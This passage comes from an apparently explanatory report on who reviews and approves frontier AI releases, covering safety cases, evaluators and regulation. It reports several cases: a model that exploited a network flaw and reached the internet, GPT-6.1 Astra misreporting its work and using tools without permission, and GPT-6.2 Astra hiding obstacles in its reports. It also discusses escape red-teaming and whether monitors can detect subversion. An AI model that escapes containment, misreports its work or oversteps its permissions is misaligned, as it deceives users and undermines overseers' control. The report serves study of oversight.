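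Capture of the reviewers is harder to deal with. A company that appoints and pays its reviewers can choose agreeable ones, and even independent reviewers may come to see their job as helping products through. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, complain that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some people, to be got through before the real work starts. They want reviewers to look at projects again afterwards. For an AI release, reviewers could write down which harms they expect and publish a comparison with what happened a year later. The public could then see if a board kept approving harmful models. Fixed terms, outside appointments and a requirement that the company respond publicly to the board's advice would also help, though none of these would force the company to take the advice.

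There is also no single public opinion for a board to follow. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. People in countries with few doctors might well accept more risk for a model that gives good medical advice. A vote among a company's customers would leave out nearly everyone who bears the risk without using the model.

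The company has to answer the question even when people disagree, because releasing the model settles it in favour of those who wanted the release. By consulting people, the company can also learn why they object. In the hypothetical release, some may object to any added chance of an epidemic, and no concession will satisfy them. Others may object that a private company would keep the profits while they shared the danger, and the company could address that.

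## Who reviews and approves a release

In the United States and the European Union, an AI company doesn't need government permission to release a general-purpose model. The company's own staff do most of the reviewing, and its executives normally decide whether to release it.

### From the safety team to the board

The safety team usually knows the most about a new model, because its members run the tests, read records of what the model did and write the system card. They can advise against a release but not forbid one, and they depend on the company for their salaries and often for shares.

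In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president who oversees both research and safety. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that release cycles had "come down greatly", and he wanted safety work to shape launch decisions earlier. The change may give safety staff more influence, but it also makes their boss responsible for the research they are supposed to check. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has since quit. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his essay in The Atlantic, in which he blames the company's culture more than any missing rule and argues that the pace of launches leaves staff too little time to be careful.

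The evidence then goes to an internal committee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives this job to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company that recommends safeguards. Google DeepMind has several such committees. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, names three councils that might review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. It helps that committee members may not have built the model, but they mostly see what the safety team shows them.

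OpenAI's executives can accept or reject the group's recommendations. They also have to raise money and keep up with rivals. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Bloomberg reported that the company was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees release decisions and can halt a release under commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Its members sit on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, so they have less reason to hurry than the executives do, although the foundation owns a large stake in the business. They don't work on the models day to day, and mostly rely on the executives to tell them when a release should be halted.

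### What a safety case contains

Each of these reviewers has to reach a decision from a large body of test results, and a safety case sets out the reasoning in writing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument that the system meets the objective, the evidence for that argument, and the scope within which it holds. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and the decision-maker receives both the case and the review.

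Industries such as energy and petrochemicals used to show that a plant was safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that the rules didn't make companies think about the safety of the whole plant. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. An AI developer therefore has to show not only that it followed its own safety policy but also why a model that satisfies the policy is safe enough, which means defending the policy's thresholds.

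Suppose a company wants to offer a model through its website and must argue that the model will add less than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance that an attack with a known virus kills 1,000 people. Its argument covers the next six months and assumes that the safeguards are on and the model undergoes no major retraining. The argument might rest on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
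| Even without safeguards, the model gives novices only modest help | A laboratory trial and sets of biology questions | The trial included the steps where real attempts fail |
| The safeguards block nearly all of that help | Attacks by paid outsiders on all the safeguards at once | Real attackers are no more skilled than the testers |
| The company can block a new jailbreak within two weeks | Records of past repairs | An attacker needs help for much longer than two weeks |
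| Nobody will steal the weights | A security audit | No government will make a serious attempt |

A reviewer can challenge any line of this table. She might object to the first claim because the largest published trial had too few successes to rule out a doubling, or to the last because governments do steal software. Without the table, she would have to guess which of the many scores in the system card the company was relying on.

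The table also shows how doubts add up. Suppose that the reviewer is 95% sure of each claim. If her doubts are independent, she should be about 81% sure that all four are true, since 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. If even one false claim would raise the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000, the doubts by themselves contribute a risk of about

0.185 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/54,000

which is nearly twice the limit. The company would have to strengthen its evidence, or design its safeguards so that the release stayed within the limit even if one claim turned out to be false.

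Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a much stricter limit, in which the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be less than 1 in 10 million. They support the case with expert consultation, test results, reports from outside attackers and forecasts of later improvement. They offer it as an illustration and don't claim it would be sufficient. Evidence of this kind is far too weak to bring a reviewer's doubts down to 1 in 10 million. For now, a safety case is more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for certifying that a risk is below a given limit.

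### OpenAI's proposals

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases earlier, during training. The proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

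The guidelines cover how the company checks its training tasks, measures alignment, and contains and monitors the model. According to thezvi, staff would record dissents and imagine before the run how it might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve it. The company would also investigate the causes of any misconduct and disclose what it found. thezvi thinks this would greatly improve on current practice but wants the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too, so that approval power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

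Under the stages OpenAI described in November, a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes outside the company. The Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these decisions, with oversight from the board's committee. That wording allows decisions to be made without the group, which would then have no chance to object.

A reviewer's power to stop a model also depends on technical controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them exploited a flaw in the company's network on 20 September and reached the internet. OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Its engineers built the control into the shared computing system so that research teams don't each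 have to write their own off switch.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, criticised safety cases in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She thought that people who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system was unsafe instead. A safety case also can't directly address a hazard that its writers haven't thought of.

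The loss of a British military aircraft illustrates her worry. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before, in which it judged a fire improbable in the area where this one probably started. In 2009, a public inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors, and that nearly everyone involved had assumed an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe anyway. An independent adviser had reviewed the safety case and missed the problems.

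Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give false assurance. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. They reply that writing the argument down helps other people find its mistakes. For example, six outside reviewers could dispute Google DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires great stealth only because the company had stated it in its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "defensible" arguments, which is hard to establish unless someone has challenged them.

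The Nimrod's independent adviser was supposed to do that, so hiring a reviewer isn't enough. The reviewer also needs time, information and an incentive to find faults. A company could pay a second team to write the case against release and reward it for every objection that leads to a change. OpenAI's recorded dissents are a modest step in this direction. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from its isolated research systems. This is closer to what Leveson wanted, because a successful escape proves the containment failed.

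Unknown hazards are a harder problem. thezvi worries about a version of it in OpenAI's attempt to list all the remaining risks. No one can know that such a list is complete, but the same is true of a set of tests, or of any other basis for deciding in advance. A safety case can include measures, such as a staged release, that limit the damage from hazards the company has missed, and it can set conditions under which the company would reopen the case.

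### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In internal tests, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. The Wall Street Journal first reported these findings.

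For example, a user might ask a model to repair a program and run its tests. A model with the first fault could report that the tests had passed without having run them. A model with the second could upload the program to an outside website that the user hadn't approved.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle gets more done, but some obstacles, such as a password or a rule against using the internet, are there on purpose.

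OpenAI's statement did not name the people who made the decision. The Preparedness Framework doesn't settle who they were, because its approval procedure concerns safeguards against severe harm, and this model failed a more general standard of conduct. On CNBC, chief executive Sam Altman treated the decision as routine, according to thezvi. OpenAI said it would look for the cause of the problems, then train the same underlying model further and reward it for behaving correctly.

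The decision is evidence that voluntary review can work, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over what its own researchers had found. But it was a fairly easy case. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the company still had a new model to sell. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back the planned model, because customers would have disliked one that misreported its own work. Reporters and politicians were watching closely after the Hugging Face breach. A better test of voluntary review would be a model that customers love but that endangers other people.

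The release of GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later raises another doubt, because OpenAI released the new models despite finding a fault in them. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this fault, which it calls "blocker deception", and Infobae reported that the company was investigating the cause.

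Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra may have been reasonable. GPT-6.2 could have been much more honest overall, and failing to mention a problem may be less serious than inventing a success. But both models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users about their work. Outsiders would need to see a pass mark that OpenAI had set before the tests to know whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether the standard had changed.

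### What embedded evaluators can do

The day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to study its models and safeguards from within the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo's assignment is the closest to reviewing a safety case. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, its team of six will spend four months checking four claims about OpenAI's models: that training didn't encourage them to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce will spend six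 weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

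In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who complained that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. thezvi's main criticism is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

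Evaluators need a reputation for independence, but they also need the company to invite them back. As thezvi describes the agreements, evaluators can examine and report, but OpenAI decides whether to release. Their reports could still make a bad release embarrassing. A follow-up project by Transluce in early 2027 is supposed to include information on how test results affect releases.

### What governments can demand

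Governments have more power than evaluators, but so far they have mostly used it to require information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own policies, which OpenAI can change at any time and which can go beyond the law and define catastrophic risk differently.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that follow the Code of Practice normally send the Office a report on a model by the time they release it, but they don't have to wait for an answer.

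California requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, summarizing their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois also has a law that requires companies to report some incidents.

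American states can also go to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general called 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards. A court order would bind OpenAI, but judges can't test AI systems themselves and usually act only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI responded that it was willing to work with states on industry-wide policies.

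The federal government tests models before release under voluntary agreements, the first from 2024. The White House has reportedly considered vetting models before release, but no federal agency has general power to block a release. The government does have informal influence, as when the White House objected to Anthropic widening access to Mythos. The White House accord that President Trump signed with six companies in September 2026 includes a commitment to independent assessment of safety controls, but the accord isn't legally enforceable.

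Developers are also trying to set rules for one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to thezvi. OpenAI promises in *AI policy window* to build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a series of shared limits on AI abilities that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The first check would cover how well people can monitor the model, but OpenAI has not specified where the first limit lies or what would count as passing the check.

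| Reviewer | Legal force | What it receives | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Binding | Documents, model reports and reports of serious incidents | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but doesn't approve it first |
| California and New York | Binding, in New York from January 2027 | Published safety plans and reports of some incidents | Can seek penalties for breaking the rules, but doesn't approve models |
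| US federal testers | Voluntary | Access agreed with each company | Can advise |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Independent assessments | None |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Contract | Access agreed for each project | Can publish findings, with some limits |
| Planned standards body | Voluntary | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

A duty to report can still change what companies do, because they know regulators, journalists and lawyers may read the report. But a company that honestly reports an alarming risk and releases the model anyway may have complied with California's law.

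### Whether approval should come first

Some people want governments to approve frontier models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Two months later, *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a paper that OpenAI published, gave three reasons why these models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, companies struggle to prevent misuse after release, and abilities spread quickly to other developers. It listed licensing as one option for governments to consider.

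A reviewer who can refuse a product because the evidence is poor may prevent a harm that nobody has thought of, which partly answers Leveson's second objection. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, though she was not looking for birth defects at first. She still hadn't approved the drug when doctors discovered that it had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe.

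Requiring approval would also ease the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for changing its policy, because no developer would gain by skipping the tests if all of them needed the same permission.

Governments can hire people who are good at testing AI systems, though a common objection is that they lack the expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Regulators do often depend on the companies they regulate. The US aviation regulator, for example, delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. For governments reviewing AI systems, getting enough access and time may be more difficult than finding expertise.

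Delay is a more serious problem. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs about ten months after it accepts an application. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so at that pace a ten-month review would last through four releases. A long wait could also increase the danger inside companies, which might keep using unapproved models themselves. An approval system that covered only public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

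Regulators may also come to serve the industry. Fees from companies pay for nearly half of the FDA's budget, and staff sometimes leave for jobs at the companies they used to regulate. Large developers could benefit from a costly licence that keeps smaller rivals out. To reduce these risks, a regulator could exempt models well below the frontier and publish the reasons for its decisions, so that outsiders could notice if it never refused anything. A standards body run by the leading developers would be more likely to serve the industry than a government agency would.

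Some critics worry that strict approval would only hand the lead to foreign companies. A government can require a licence for any hosted model sold in its country, including foreign ones, as it does with imported drugs, but it can't easily stop people downloading weights. In 2026, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, a one-month review would be shorter than the gap, but a ten-month review could let the public download an equally capable model before the licensed one was released. China also makes companies register public chatbots and test them before launch, though largely for forbidden political content.

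The hardest part may be deciding what the licence covers. A company would need a new licence for every small update if each covered only one exact model, but could change a model a great deal without asking if the licence covered a family of models. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of improvement in tools and prompts, and for further training using up to about 10% of the original computing power, after which the developer must write a new safety case. But the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering might well have stayed within those limits. A licence would therefore need to depend on behaviour too, for example by requiring a new review if results on a standard set of conduct tests got worse by more than a stated amount. The FDA's advance plans for changes to AI medical devices work in a similar way.

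The rule for starting a drug trial may suit AI better than the rule for selling a drug. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its evidence to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders it to wait. An AI developer could submit a safety case before first giving its staff wide access to a powerful model, and again before public release. The regulator would have 30 days to object and would need the power to extend that time if the evidence was poor. An overworked regulator might let a dangerous model through by doing nothing, but no release would have to wait ten months.
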